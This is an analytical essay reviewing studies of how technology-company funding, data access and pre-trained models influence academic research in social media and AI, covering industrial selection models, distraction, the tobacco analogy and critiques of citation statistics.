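1 − 0.701² ≈ 0.51

That would add about 51 papers and bring the share to 83 percent, a little above the published figure. The number 194 may explain the difference. It is 66 percent of 295, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that rate for the papers with an academic editor. If authors' ties were as common in the other 128 papers as in the whole collection, about 173 papers would have a known tie, and the same calculation would give 80 percent. The discrepancy has little effect on the result, and the published interval of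 74 to 85 percent covers both figures.

A bigger problem is that people can misread the 80 percent figure. It shows that journals would struggle to find six people with no connection to these companies, but not that a company influenced four out of five papers. If a paper involves three authors, an editor and two reviewers, and each has an independent 21 percent chance of a company tie, 76 percent of papers would involve at least one tied person. A high total is almost unavoidable when a fifth of a field has ties and a single tie is enough for a paper to count.

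### Topics and attention

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also grouped the papers into five topics of 31 to 82 papers each, based on overlap in their reference lists.

| Topic | Company ties compared with the 49% average |
|---|---|
| Misinformation sharing | More common |
| Platform dynamics | Less common |
| Mental health | About as expected |
| Social network analysis | About as expected |
| Political behaviour | About as expected |

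The group with the most ties often used experiments to study why people share false headlines, while the group with the fewest looked more at the structure and dynamics of networks, which might reveal harm from a platform's design. This pattern fits the worry that companies draw attention towards users' choices and away from their own products. But companies may simply have supported people who already studied users, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell these explanations apart. The mental health result is a counterexample, because companies would seem to have just as much reason to steer research on whether their products harm teenagers.

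Papers with company ties received about twice as much attention as the others, including academic citations, news stories and references in policy documents. Possible reasons are that companies can offer data nobody else has, may publicise the results, and may work with researchers who were already prominent. The advantage didn't hold for every topic. Papers on misinformation sharing had about half as many citations each as papers on platform dynamics, even though company ties were more common among them. There were nearly twice as many misinformation papers, so the two topics had similar citation totals.

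These figures cover only social media research in a few prestigious journals, so they don't show how often AI researchers disclose company ties. AI researchers may disclose more, since such ties are so common in their field that few would be embarrassed to mention them, or less, because their conferences have looser rules.

### What acknowledgements reveal about language technology

The closest evidence for AI comes from the acknowledgements at the end of papers, where authors thank funders and colleagues. *An Analysis of Acknowledgments in NLP Conference Proceedings* (Wu, 2022) extracted 7,838 acknowledgements from ACL and EMNLP papers published between 2005 and 2021, then used software to identify the organisations thanked.

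| Company | Mentions | Mentions per 100 acknowledgements |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 576 | 7.3 |
| Nvidia | 224 | 2.9 |
| Microsoft | 182 | 2.3 |
| Amazon | 161 | 2.1 |
| Facebook | 120 | 1.5 |
| Bloomberg | 77 | 1.0 |
| Adobe | 34 | 0.4 |
| Salesforce | 28 | 0.4 |
| eBay | 19 | 0.2 |
| Apple | 18 | 0.2 |

Authors thanked most of these companies for research awards, gifts or doctoral fellowships. Together the companies are mentioned 1,439 times, so they appear in at most 18 percent of the acknowledgements, and in fewer if some authors thanked several companies. China's main science funder alone is mentioned 2,408 times.

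Nvidia ranks second because of its gifts of graphics processors, which authors began to acknowledge in 2014. Donated equipment is hard to find in official statistics, and the 224 mentions of Nvidia don't show how many other authors used a donated processor without mentioning it.

In the last few years of the data, about 21 percent of papers had no acknowledgements section. Wu notes that the section wasn't mandatory and suggests that some authors may have had no funding or outside help to report. Others may have left it out to save time. A reader can't distinguish an unfunded paper from one whose authors forgot to name their funder, so a mandatory statement is useful even when there is no funding to report.

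Authors' habits also depend on conference templates. When the organisers changed the spelling of "Acknowledgments" in their template in 2021, many authors followed, though almost half of the headings still didn't match. If authors copy headings from the template, some of them probably omit a funding statement because the template has no heading for it.

Acknowledgements alone can also make a company that gave many grants look like a minor funder. In the earlier survey of ACL authors' CVs and websites, IBM had given more grants than any company except Google's parent. Yet IBM isn't among Wu's ten most acknowledged companies, which implies that Wu's software found it no more than 18 times in 17 years of papers. IBM's grants may have been older, or may have gone to students who didn't thank it in their papers. The software may also have failed to recognise the name.

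## How funding can change research without dictating results

A company's name in a paper's acknowledgements doesn't show whether its money affected the research. In the crudest case, a researcher might bend a finding to please the company. But company money could also change what a field believes even if every researcher in it is honest. Critics have proposed several ways this could happen, and the usual defences of company funding are much stronger against some of these than others.

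### Funding methods that already suit the company

Suppose 100 laboratories each publish one study a year on whether a company's product harms its users. Fifty use a method that finds harm 60 percent of the time, and the other fifty use one that finds it 20 percent of the time. The company then pays the second group to do more studies.

| Output of the second group | Studies that find harm | All studies | Share that find harm |
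|---|---|---|---|
| Before company funding | 30 + 10 = 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Doubled | 30 + 20 = 50 | 150 | 33% |
| Quadrupled | 30 + 40 = 70 | 250 | 28% |

A company can shift a field's results without changing any researcher's mind, by funding researchers whose methods already tend to produce results it favors. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, call this industrial selection. It requires researchers who disagree about methods, a company that can choose whom to fund, and a field that rewards the most productive people.

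The effect can continue after the funding ends, because productive laboratories train more students. If newcomers take up each method in proportion to the number of studies that use it, and the second group's output doubles, two thirds of them will learn the second method. Once the newcomers have replaced the older generation, only 33 percent of studies will find harm, even if the company has stopped paying.

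These are large interventions, though. To double the second group's output, the company would have to fund a third of all studies in the field, but only about a tenth of papers at leading AI conferences name a company funder. If the extra studies made up a tenth of the total, the share finding harm would fall from 40 to 38 percent. Selection is more likely to matter in a narrow speciality where one company funds much of the work.

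The example also leaves open which method is right. If the product rarely does harm, the company has moved the field closer to the truth. The worry is that a company that chooses methods by their results has no reason to care whether they are right.

Holman and Bruner's real case comes from heart medicine. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown at Harvard warned that the drugs could make the problem worse, and the Harvard team measured whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, a test that took days or weeks instead of years. Drug companies funded the quicker method, and it gradually became the default, even among researchers without company money. In 1989, a large randomised trial found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By then, according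 to an estimate that Holman and Bruner cite, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

In 1978, before working with the industry, Morganroth recommended much the same methods as in 1986. Winkle changed course after noticing potentially deadly side effects, and the companies cancelled his contracts. Records like these can separate selection from corruption, because they show what researchers believed before they were funded. Bak-Coleman and colleagues couldn't make that distinction in their data on social media papers. A test in AI would need evidence of researchers' views before funding and a comparison group of unfunded researchers.

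### Simulating honest scientists

The money might still have swayed the cardiologists without their noticing, so Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which funding can't affect anyone's judgement. Twenty scientists compare a drug with no treatment. The drug is worse, with a true success rate of 45 percent against 50 percent for no treatment, but each scientist's method has its own small bias in measuring these rates.

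In each round, the scientists run 50 to 100 trials of whichever option they think is better. They then update their beliefs from their own and their colleagues' results using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Occasionally a scientist leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field, most likely someone productive.

The company funds any scientist whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than three percentage points. Funding adds 20 trials a round in one version of the model and 100 in another. The more the company gives, the fewer scientists end up preferring no treatment. If all the scientists use the same method, the company can't select among them. But variation in methods does harm even without company funding, because unfunded communities often settle on the drug when their methods vary enough.

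Public money can make the company's effect worse. In a further version of the model, a government agency funds scientists who run more than 75 trials a round. A scientist who can run only 60 wouldn't qualify, but 20 more funded by the company would take her to 80 and qualify her for the agency's money too. The community does much better if the agency ignores company-funded trials when it decides whom to support.

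Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that no company could know in advance how each scientist's results will turn out. In their simulation, the company starts without this knowledge and learns over 400 rounds which of 100 scientists produce results it likes. The company still pulls the community away from the truth, and does so more easily when methods are more varied. Adding a second funder that chooses scientists at random weakens the effect.

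This answers the objection about knowledge, but the simulation gives the company other advantages. The company can afford to fund every scientist, and the scientists learn only from funded studies, so when it is the sole funder, it has paid for all the new evidence anyone sees. No company is close to funding all AI research.

Neither simulation shows how often selection happens. The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* treats Holman and Bruner's model as a counterexample to the idea that industry corrupts science by corrupting researchers. A counterexample is a modest use of a simulation, but this one matters for policy because ethics training and conflict-of-interest statements target individuals.

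Companies can add to the effect by publicising the favourable studies. According to *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), selective funding and selective sharing reinforce each other, because the funding produces more favourable results to share.

The most promising reply is that regulators can decide which methods count. Beyermann argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* that the rules for bringing a drug to market limit selection by reducing the variety of methods. If a regulator insists on survival data, a company gains little by funding researchers who measure heartbeats. But the US drug regulator oversaw the heart drugs too, so this works only if the regulator picks a good method. AI researchers who study social harms have no agreed test, so a company has many methods to choose from.

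### Sound research on another cause

A company can also fund sound research on a question other than whether its product is harmful. Coca-Cola funded research on exercise and obesity, and its critics didn't accuse the scientists of fraud or poor work. O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) explain in *Industrial Distraction* how such research can still mislead. Lack of exercise does contribute to obesity, but the more people blame it, the less they may blame sugary drinks.

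In one of their examples, someone starts with a 60 percent belief that sugary drinks are driving up obesity and, separately, a 40 percent belief that inactivity is. Obesity has a 90 percent chance of rising if both causes are at work, 80 percent if only one is, and 10 percent if neither is. The chances of each combination occurring along with a rise in obesity are:

| Causes at work | Calculation | Chance |
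|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.216 |
| Drinks only | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.288 |
| Inactivity only | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.128 |
| Neither | 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.024 |
| Total | | 0.656 |

When she learns that obesity has risen, her belief that drinks are a cause should go up to:

(0.216 + 0.288) ÷ 0.656 ≈ 0.77

If she then learns for certain that inactivity is a cause, only the first and third rows remain possible, and her belief about drinks should fall to:

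0.216 ÷ (0.216 + 0.128) ≈ 0.63

Everything she learned was true and she reasoned correctly, but she is now 14 percentage points less confident that sugary drinks are to blame, an effect statisticians call "explaining away".

O'Connor and Freeborn argue that accurate research can still mislead her, because companies choose which evidence she gets and she sees too little about their products. On the evidence she has, 63 percent is the right answer, but if she had also seen conclusive research on sugary drinks, she would have known that both causes were real. The harm therefore depends on what happens to the other research. The money does little damage if Coca-Cola pays for extra exercise studies while other people study sugar as much as before, and the public hears about both.

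*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology companies use distraction to shift blame from their products to their users. Facebook produced a study arguing that users were more responsible for polarisation than its algorithm was. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or helped with research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false stories.

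A company that sincerely wanted less misinformation might also fund research on nudges such as labels, because they are easy to test and a platform can adopt them quickly. To show that this funding distracted from platform design, one would need evidence that research on design shrank, or failed to grow, because the money went to nudges instead.

Distraction can also mean drawing attention to a policy's side effects. Politicians backed by oil and gas companies have publicised the danger wind turbines pose to birds. That danger is real, but fossil fuels harm birds more. O'Connor and Freeborn also count promoting remedies that don't work, such as cigarette filters, as distraction, but that usually takes false claims as well as selective attention.

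### Proposals written to please the funder

A professor who needs money may change her research plans to get it. Companies make this easy by naming topics in their calls for proposals. Abdalla and Abdalla think applicants will come under pressure to make their work more agreeable to companies, even if nobody intends to manipulate them.

Funding can change something as small as how a researcher defines a word. The Princeton CITP post gives the example of privacy, which a company might define differently from a consumer group. Abdalla and Abdalla describe a workshop organised by Google researchers that dealt mostly with keeping data safe from attackers and less with privacy as a human right. A professor who proposes a project on encryption may do excellent work without asking whether the company should have collected the data.

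A company's call for proposals can change what applicants study only if they can guess what the company wants and have no easier way to fund their original idea. Losing applicants would provide a good test, because they adjusted their plans but got no money. If their later work also moved towards the company's topics, the call itself probably had an effect. That comparison would need the rejected proposals, which companies don't publish.

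Thomas Dietterich, commenting under the Princeton CITP post, replied that academics, companies and governments share many priorities, such as making AI systems more secure, easier to explain and less demanding of computing power. A professor who already planned to work on those problems gives up nothing by applying for company funding. Dietterich also suggested that academics may be setting companies' research agendas, because companies have hired so many professors.

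Dietterich made an exception for research on AI's social effects and on who gains or loses power from it. He thought universities must act as a counterweight to industry in this area, and that researchers who take company money for such work should be ready to lose it. The critics disagree with him about most of computer science, but they agree that the risk is greatest here.

### Data that only the company has

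Some researchers need a company's data or models more than its money. If they have no adequate substitute, the company can influence a study by deciding what to share, even without paying them.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues describe how this has worked in social media research. The companies' data tools have mostly shown what users post and click on, and very little of what the platforms show them. Researchers have therefore studied users more than platform design. A company trying to distract researchers would want the same shift of attention, but no one had to plan it for it to happen.

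The terms of data access can also affect research. Companies often require researchers to delete any post that the platform has removed, which protects privacy but leads researchers to undercount harmful content. X told some academics to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. In another project, researchers waited almost two years for Facebook data and had written several papers before anyone noticed that nearly half of the users with known political preferences were missing. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues found no sign that the omission was deliberate.

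In the best-known collaboration, academics and Meta studied the effects of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Meta had to approve every experiment, and the independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta also took 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period and did not disclose them to readers of the original papers. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues compare this to fitting filters to a factory's chimneys only while someone measures the pollution.

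They also criticise the statistics. In one experiment, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6 percent among people who left the platform. The result was significant by the usual standard (p = 0.015), but not after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes (p = 0.076). Meta researchers had used a looser threshold of 0.1 in an earlier study of Facebook's benefits. The contrast is awkward for Meta, but it is weak evidence that the company tilted the result, because correcting for many tests is good practice and different people wrote the two papers.

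In a newer project, Meta restricts the data more directly. It agreed to give four laboratories data on teenagers' use of its platform, but they may not request the content the teenagers saw. In Meta's own research, content close to the subject of eating disorders made up 10.5 percent of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3 percent for other teenagers. Without the content, the four laboratories can't check that finding or look for similar ones.

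AI researchers can partly avoid depending on developers for access, because they can download some capable models and test them without permission. But they can't use those models to learn what people ask a commercial chatbot or how its safeguards work in daily use.

Researchers could look for this kind of influence by comparing studies that used company-approved data with studies of the same question that used data from other sources, such as records donated by users. The strongest defence of these collaborations is that the research may not happen without them. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues partly accept this, and don't want universities and industry to separate completely.

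### Silence, and review before publication

A gift may leave a professor's research unchanged and still make her less willing to criticise the company in public. She only has to believe that criticism could lose her the next gift. Imperial Tobacco gave people reason to believe this when it stopped funding a conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

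Abdalla and Abdalla say that Toronto's Vector Institute, which gets some of its money from industry, has been largely quiet about ethical issues involving its funders. They add that the funding isn't necessarily the reason. Silence is poor evidence of influence, since most researchers never publicly criticise any company. Stronger evidence would be the same researchers criticising a company less while it was funding them than before or afterwards.

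Tenured professors can't lose their jobs over a lost gift, and some criticise companies that fund them. They may still worry about their students, whose stipends can depend on the next award.

Contractual review is easier to investigate because the terms are in writing. The usual clause doesn't let a company change a paper's conclusions, so a university can prevent most influence of this kind by refusing to sign anything stronger. Comparing drafts from before and after a review would show whether companies ask for more than the contract allows.

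Papers written with company staff are less protected from company influence. Leaked documents show that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations teams on certain topics. Those instructions could also affect academic co-authors. Abdalla and Abdalla suspect that grants to universities may go through similar checks, but have no documents to show it.

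### The comparison with tobacco

Abdalla and Abdalla use the history of the tobacco industry to argue that these risks deserve more attention. In 1954, as evidence linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with public health experts. They also set up a research council, which by 1986 claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the research was good, but most of the money funded work unrelated to tobacco's health effects.

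The argument's first premise is that technology companies increased their support for research on AI ethics because the public had turned against them, as it had against tobacco companies. The timing fits, since public opinion of technology companies worsened in the second half of the 2010s. But AI was also becoming much more useful to them in those years, which would have given them a reason to fund research even if public opinion had stayed favorable.

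The rest of the argument matches four aims of tobacco funding with things that technology companies have done.

| Aim of tobacco funding | What tobacco companies did | Claimed parallel in technology |
|---|---|---|
| Look socially responsible | Showed jurors a list of the universities they supported | Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that independent academics would study election abuse on Facebook |
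| Influence universities' decisions | Withdrew money from a university conference | Sponsored AI conferences and supplied workshop organisers |
| Influence research questions | Refused proposals that treated smoking as dangerous | Google told its own scientists to write positively |
| Find sympathetic academics | Recruited scientists to testify against regulation | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, took advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund |

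The first parallel is sound but proves little, because a company can boast about research it hasn't influenced. The second is the weakest, because Abdalla and Abdalla give no example of a technology company punishing a university as Imperial Tobacco did. They do show that all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent link to a large technology company, which may have affected what people discussed there. The third rests on instructions to Google's employees, who are in a different position from professors with grants.

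The fourth has the best evidence. A former Google policy employee described deliberately using a professor to influence policy. According to a campaign group's report, Schmidt once cited a Google-funded paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning who had paid for it. These examples concern lobbying, so they provide little evidence about whether grants change technical research on AI.

Abdalla and Abdalla concede that they have no internal documents to prove intent, that most people think the technology industry has done more good than harm, and that the harm it does is harder to trace than a death from lung cancer. But they don't need to prove intent, because a company that simply funds researchers it agrees with could create a selection effect without intending to.

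They also say they chose tobacco partly for its "negative gut reaction", after early readers became defensive. That may have got them a hearing, but disgust at cigarettes isn't evidence about AI. The New Statesman (2021) reported that some researchers welcomed the comparison, while academics at one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial". That charge seems unfair, since the paper says it has no proof of a plan, though an analogy with an actual conspiracy was likely to provoke it.

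*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) later used the comparison to argue that an industry facing regulation benefits when people dwell on scientific controversy and call for more research. It objects that five of the seventeen authors on one AI policy article hadn't disclosed their links to companies. Those five held company posts or had founded companies, which is a much closer tie than a research grant.

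### How far the usual replies go

Defenders of company funding often argue that peer review protects research, that gifts come without conditions, and that academics can choose between many funders. The table shows how well each argument addresses each way company money or data could influence research.

| Possible influence | Peer review | Gifts without conditions | Many competing funders |
|---|---|---|---|
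| Selecting favourable methods | Little help | No help | Helps if the funders want different results |
| Distracting research | Little help | No help | Helps if rivals study each other's products |
| Proposals shaped to please | No help | No help | Helps if someone else will fund the original idea |
| Dependence on company data | Some help | No help | Helps only if another source has similar data |
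| Reluctance to criticise | No help | Some help | Some help |
| Contractual review | No help | Blocks it | Helps professors refuse bad terms |

Peer reviewers can question a dataset that a company supplied, but they can't see the proposal a professor abandoned or the draft she wrote before the company's lawyers read it. Peer review also doesn't stop selection or distraction if each study is sound. Abdalla and Abdalla add that medical journals had peer review throughout the tobacco era. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto point out that company-sponsored medical trials do at least as well as others on standard quality checks, but their results favour the sponsor more often.

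A gift without conditions gives the company no contractual right to review the professor's work, and leaves her free to publish what she finds. But by then she has written a proposal to win the company's approval, and the company has chosen to fund her. Pointing to the lack of conditions is therefore strongest as a reply to concerns about direct control, and doesn't address how companies select the researchers they fund.

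Competition between funders is more useful, provided they want different things. The sugar industry funded research on fat and heart disease, while egg and dairy groups funded research on sugar and heart disease. Together they paid for work on both causes, though neither side intended to. Technology companies sometimes check each other in the same way. Oracle, for example, funded a campaign group that investigated Google's payments to academics. Google dismissed the group's work because of who had paid for it, and Abdalla and Abdalla note that in doing so Google accepted their point about funding.

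Competition between funders doesn't help when their interests coincide. Google and Microsoft might each fund a study critical of the other's chatbot, but neither has much reason to fund research that supports regulating both.

Another reply is that all funders steer research. Glyn Adgie, commenting under the Princeton CITP post, asked whether politicians would be any better than companies. Dietterich answered that peer review largely shields the US National Science Foundation from political pressure. His answer is less convincing now that the Trump administration has cancelled many existing federal research grants.

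All the influences in the table remain possible under Adgie's point, but critics need evidence that company money distorts research more, or in a worse direction, than the money that would replace it. A government may neglect research that embarrasses it, and a foundation may favour its founder's causes. A field with several kinds of funder is safer than one with a single kind, as long as the funders don't all reward the same people. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, an unbiased government agency still strengthened the company's influence by rewarding the scientists whom the company had made productive.

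## Evidence on what gets studied

Company-funded AI papers cover much the same broad subjects as other AI papers. That could mean company money has little effect on what academics study, or that companies influence funded and unfunded researchers alike. The best evidence that companies can redirect academics comes from other fields and from professors who also work for a company. None of this evidence compares what AI professors studied before and after receiving a company grant.

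### Small differences between funded and unfunded papers

At the ten conferences that Gnewuch and Ruas studied, papers naming a company funder covered much the same mix of subjects as all papers, which suggests that companies did not pay for only a narrow range of AI research. Language technology accounted for 31 percent of the papers that named a company funder between 2018 and 2022, compared with about 28 percent of all the conferences' papers. The corresponding shares were 27 and about 27 percent for computer vision, and 3 and about 5 percent for web search and information retrieval.

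The papers' reference lists also differ only slightly. In industry-funded papers, 77 percent of citations were to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75 percent in papers with public or non-profit funding and 72 percent in unfunded papers. The four most-cited fields were the same in all three groups. Gnewuch and Ruas conclude that industry-funded research is less diverse, but a different mix of topics could explain a gap this small. For example, industry-funded papers cited more linguistics, which is expected because slightly more of them were about language technology.

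Industry-funded papers also cited slightly newer work, with an average age of 4.79 years, compared with 4.92 years for publicly funded papers. The gap is too large to be sampling error in a dataset this size, but it is only about seven weeks. For unfunded papers, Gnewuch and Ruas give an average of 5.03 years in their text and 5.08 in an appendix, so the gap between industry-funded and unfunded papers is three months or a little more.

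They also describe industry-funded research as increasingly insular, because it cites other industry-funded research more than average. Their measure takes the share of a group's citations that go to industry-funded papers and subtracts the average share for all three groups. For industry-funded papers the result is two percentage points. That average includes the industry-funded papers themselves, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. If *a* is their share and *b* and *c* are the shares for the other two groups, then:

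a − (a + b + c) ÷ 3 = 2, so a − (b + c) ÷ 2 = 3

Industry-funded papers therefore cited each other about three points more than other papers cited them. The gap was even larger for publicly funded papers and for unfunded papers, so this pattern isn't unique to industry funding.

Between 2018 and 2022, the share of references going to industry-funded work rose by 41 percent in industry-funded papers, 44 percent in publicly funded papers and 39 percent in unfunded ones. These similar increases don't fit the claim of growing insularity either.

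These comparisons could miss the changes that critics worry about most. A paper on making a chatbot more persuasive and a paper on the harm such a chatbot does might both cite linguistics and machine learning, and work of the same age. In social media research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found differences in company ties only when they sorted papers into much narrower topics. Nobody has published a similar breakdown for company-funded AI papers at these conferences.

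### Are company-funded papers more influential?

Companies could also affect a field's direction by funding the papers that other researchers follow. Industry-funded papers get more citations: their median is 86, compared with 44 for publicly funded papers and 10 for unfunded ones. But Gnewuch and Ruas exaggerate the difference by reporting that 12 percent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of publicly funded papers and 2 percent of unfunded ones.

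They calculated those percentages from the h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* papers in a group have at least *h* citations each. Industry-funded papers had an h-index of 570, so 570 of the 4,801 papers, or 12 percent, counted as highly cited. A paper with 600 citations would count as highly cited if a company had funded it, but would need 893 if its funding were public.

Dividing the h-index by the number of papers also favours small groups. Suppose a group has 100 papers, and each paper's citations equal 900 divided by its rank, so the most cited has 900, the next 450 and the next 300. The group's h-index is 30, or 30 percent of its papers. Four such groups combined have 400 papers and an h-index of 60, which is only 15 percent, although the papers are no better or worse.

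In this example the percentage falls with the square root of the group's size. The last column of the table shows what each group would score with 4,801 papers, estimated by the same rule.

| Funding named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | h-index | h-index as share of papers | Estimate at equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 570 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 893 | 3.5% | 8.1% |
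| None | 19,820 | 10 | 380 | 1.9% | 3.9% |

The adjustment is rough because real citations don't follow the rule exactly, but it removes about half of the gap between industry and public funding. The medians are a better guide because they don't depend on group size. The median industry-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the median publicly funded one.

Funding still says little about how often any particular paper is cited. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and conclude that funding type accounts for 13.3 percent of the variance. The share of variance is the square of the correlation:

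0.133² ≈ 0.018, or about 2 percent

It is also unclear how they calculated the correlation, because they attribute it to Levene's test, which checks whether groups are equally spread out and doesn't produce a correlation.

Companies may fund people whose work would have attracted attention anyway. *I, Google* (Yue, 2023) found that papers with company authors at top AI conferences averaged 115 citations in five years, about 200 percent more than the average of 38 for other papers. When Yue compared papers that the same researcher had written in the same year with company and university teams, the gap shrank to between 12 and 44 percent, depending on the statistical method. Most of the original gap therefore came from differences between the researchers. Yue studied employment, not grants, but companies also choose who receives their grants.

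### What AI academics say

Interviews can reveal choices that reference lists don't show. Between May 2022 and March 2023, Berman, Williams and Cohen interviewed 90 academics for *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research* (2024). The academics were in six university research networks with "AI" in their branding, two each in the United States, Britain and Australia. One said industry's money had a "gravitational influence" on universities.

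Some of the academics had changed their research to match what companies wanted. Others were more worried that companies would lose interest in their work and that hype about AI would raise expectations they couldn't meet. Many had also come to describe their goals much as a technology firm would. They wanted research that could "scale", meaning that people would use their models or datasets in many different settings.

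Much of the pressure to work with companies came from universities and governments. National funders reward research with practical impact, which often means a partnership outside the university. A network's public funding and a researcher's promotion may both depend on industry partnerships. One humanities scholar said their research was shaped by the need for a career that the university would recognise and an agenda that someone would fund. A professor under this pressure might move towards a company's interests while funded entirely by public money, and a comparison of funding sources would count any resulting paper as publicly funded.

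The academics resisted partly by arguing against narrow definitions of AI, which could shut out promising research, and by describing their own projects in ways that made them seem closer to companies' interests. An interviewee said humanities researchers were "rebranding" themselves as specialists in AI ethics because that was where a little money remained. Recognition as an AI researcher can bring both money and status, as Berman and colleagues point out in *The benefits of being between (many) fields*.

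Rebranding makes changes in research topic hard to measure. A philosopher who adds "AI" to the title of a project on responsibility may be doing the same research as before, but software that sorts papers by title would record a move into AI. The software would also miss a real change if a researcher kept a familiar title but dropped a question that a company might dislike.

The interviews show that some academics adjust their research for companies, but not how many, because Berman and colleagues don't report how often each view came up. They recruited some participants through other participants, and all 90 belonged to networks that exist partly to connect universities with industry. Academics who avoided companies were probably less likely to be in the sample.

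### Company models without company grants

Companies can also influence an academic's research by supplying the tools. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, examined 100 randomly chosen papers from the 2022 language-technology conference EMNLP. Of these, 87 used at least one pre-trained model, meaning one already trained on large amounts of text. The share was 86 percent both for papers by academics alone and for papers with a company author. Companies had produced nearly all of these models.

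Few academics could have built their own models. Aitken and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model with 11 billion parameters, already modest by 2023 standards, cost well over $1.3 million. That is at least 13 times the usual limit on a faculty award, so one award would not pay for a professor to train such a model instead of using a company's.

Reviewers added to the pressure. The 100 papers contained 73 claims to have beaten the best previous result on some test, though one paper with such a claim had scored worse than earlier work on nearly every measure. A professor who wants to beat the record usually has to start from the strongest available model and work on a task it can do, so her topic depends partly on what a company has released, even if she has never applied for its money.

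Aitken and colleagues probably overstate how unusual this reliance is. They found that most of the key 2022 publications cited in the papers, including datasets and previous best results, had a company author. Because only 13.3 percent of papers in ACL's archive had one, they conclude that reliance on industry is more than three times what one would expect. But 44 of the 100 papers they studied had a company author. Against that baseline, a bare majority of citations would be only slightly more than expected. The figure of 87 papers using a pre-trained model is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the baseline.

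Aitken and colleagues acknowledge that using a company's model doesn't prove that the company has captured the research. A free model may let a professor study a question she already wanted to answer. In the sample, 11 of the 50 academic papers interpreted or analysed existing models, which needs less computing power, compared with 5 of the 44 papers with a company author. These numbers are too small to establish a difference.

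Reliance on company models could also explain why Gnewuch and Ruas found small gaps between funded and unfunded papers. If companies shape everyone's research through the models they release, the two groups will look alike however strong that influence is. Comparing them can show only the additional effect of a grant.

### Closer tests of cause and effect

Showing that a company changed someone's research requires knowing what that person would have studied otherwise. For AI, Yue's comparison of papers by the same researcher comes closest to showing such a change. It covers 3,965 researchers who listed both a university and a company as employers on the same paper.

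Papers with only company affiliations were 6.8 percentage points more likely to be in computer science than papers whose authors were all at universities. They were 2.6 points less likely to be in medicine and 2.3 points less likely to be in biochemistry. Because these researchers rarely worked on either subject, those differences amount to relative drops of 53 percent for medicine and 74 percent for biochemistry. Yue interprets this as a shift towards the technology companies' commercial interests.

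But the researchers may not have given anything up. In 2018, Joelle Pineau was both a professor at McGill University and a research leader at Facebook. That year she worked with industry colleagues on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and published with university colleagues on cancer treatment in mice and on a smart wheelchair. She could have worked on the same mix of topics without the Facebook job, and taken each project to the team best suited to it. Yue finds this explanation unlikely for the citation results, but it is harder to dismiss for topics.

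Pineau's case also shows why findings about employment may not apply to grants. According to a profile that Yue quotes, Google, Samsung and Huawei funded Pineau's healthcare research at McGill. In Yue's data, researchers did less of this kind of work with company teams, but here company grants were supporting it.

A larger study, *How Does Industry Shape Academic Science?* (Xia, 2024), covers all academic fields. It compares academics in American counties that won a competition for a large new plant with similar academics in counties that narrowly lost. After a win, local academics wrote 19.7 percent more papers relevant to the plant's business. Their total output didn't fall, and their papers were cited slightly more often.

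Companies' money seems to have mattered, because the shift occurred only around plants that funded research or employed highly skilled staff. But the shift remained when Xia excluded academics who had received grants from the companies or worked with them. It also began after the plant's announcement, on average about two years before the plant arrived. Xia attributes this to academics turning to subjects that might attract money or partners in future. If AI professors do the same, a list of award winners will omit many of the professors whose research the awards changed.

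Sohn (2021), in *How Local Industry R&D Shapes Academic Research*, studied a similar change in one field. In the 1980s, established agricultural companies moved into genetic engineering, which changed the kind of company research done near some universities. According to Xia, universities within 50 miles of the companies' research headquarters went on to produce about 28.5 percent more industry-relevant research. Xia cautions that these universities may have differed from the comparison group in ways the data don't capture.

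Cuts in public money can also show what happens when academics turn to private funders. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues examined grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. They looked for narrow research areas where federal funding suddenly fell by at least 40 percent and later recovered. They compared about 1,300 people who depended on those areas with a comparison group of about 16,700.

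After a funding cut, researchers' private funding rose by 29 percent in fields that received any, but their total funding still fell by 14 percent. They published about 15 percent fewer papers, and the losses were mainly in basic research and highly cited work. Their chance of being named on a patent roughly doubled, from a low base. A shortage of money alone should reduce patents as well as papers, so Babina and colleagues think the change of funder played a part. They can't separate the new funders' effect on basic research from the effect of having less money. Their measure of private funding may also include money from non-profit organisations.

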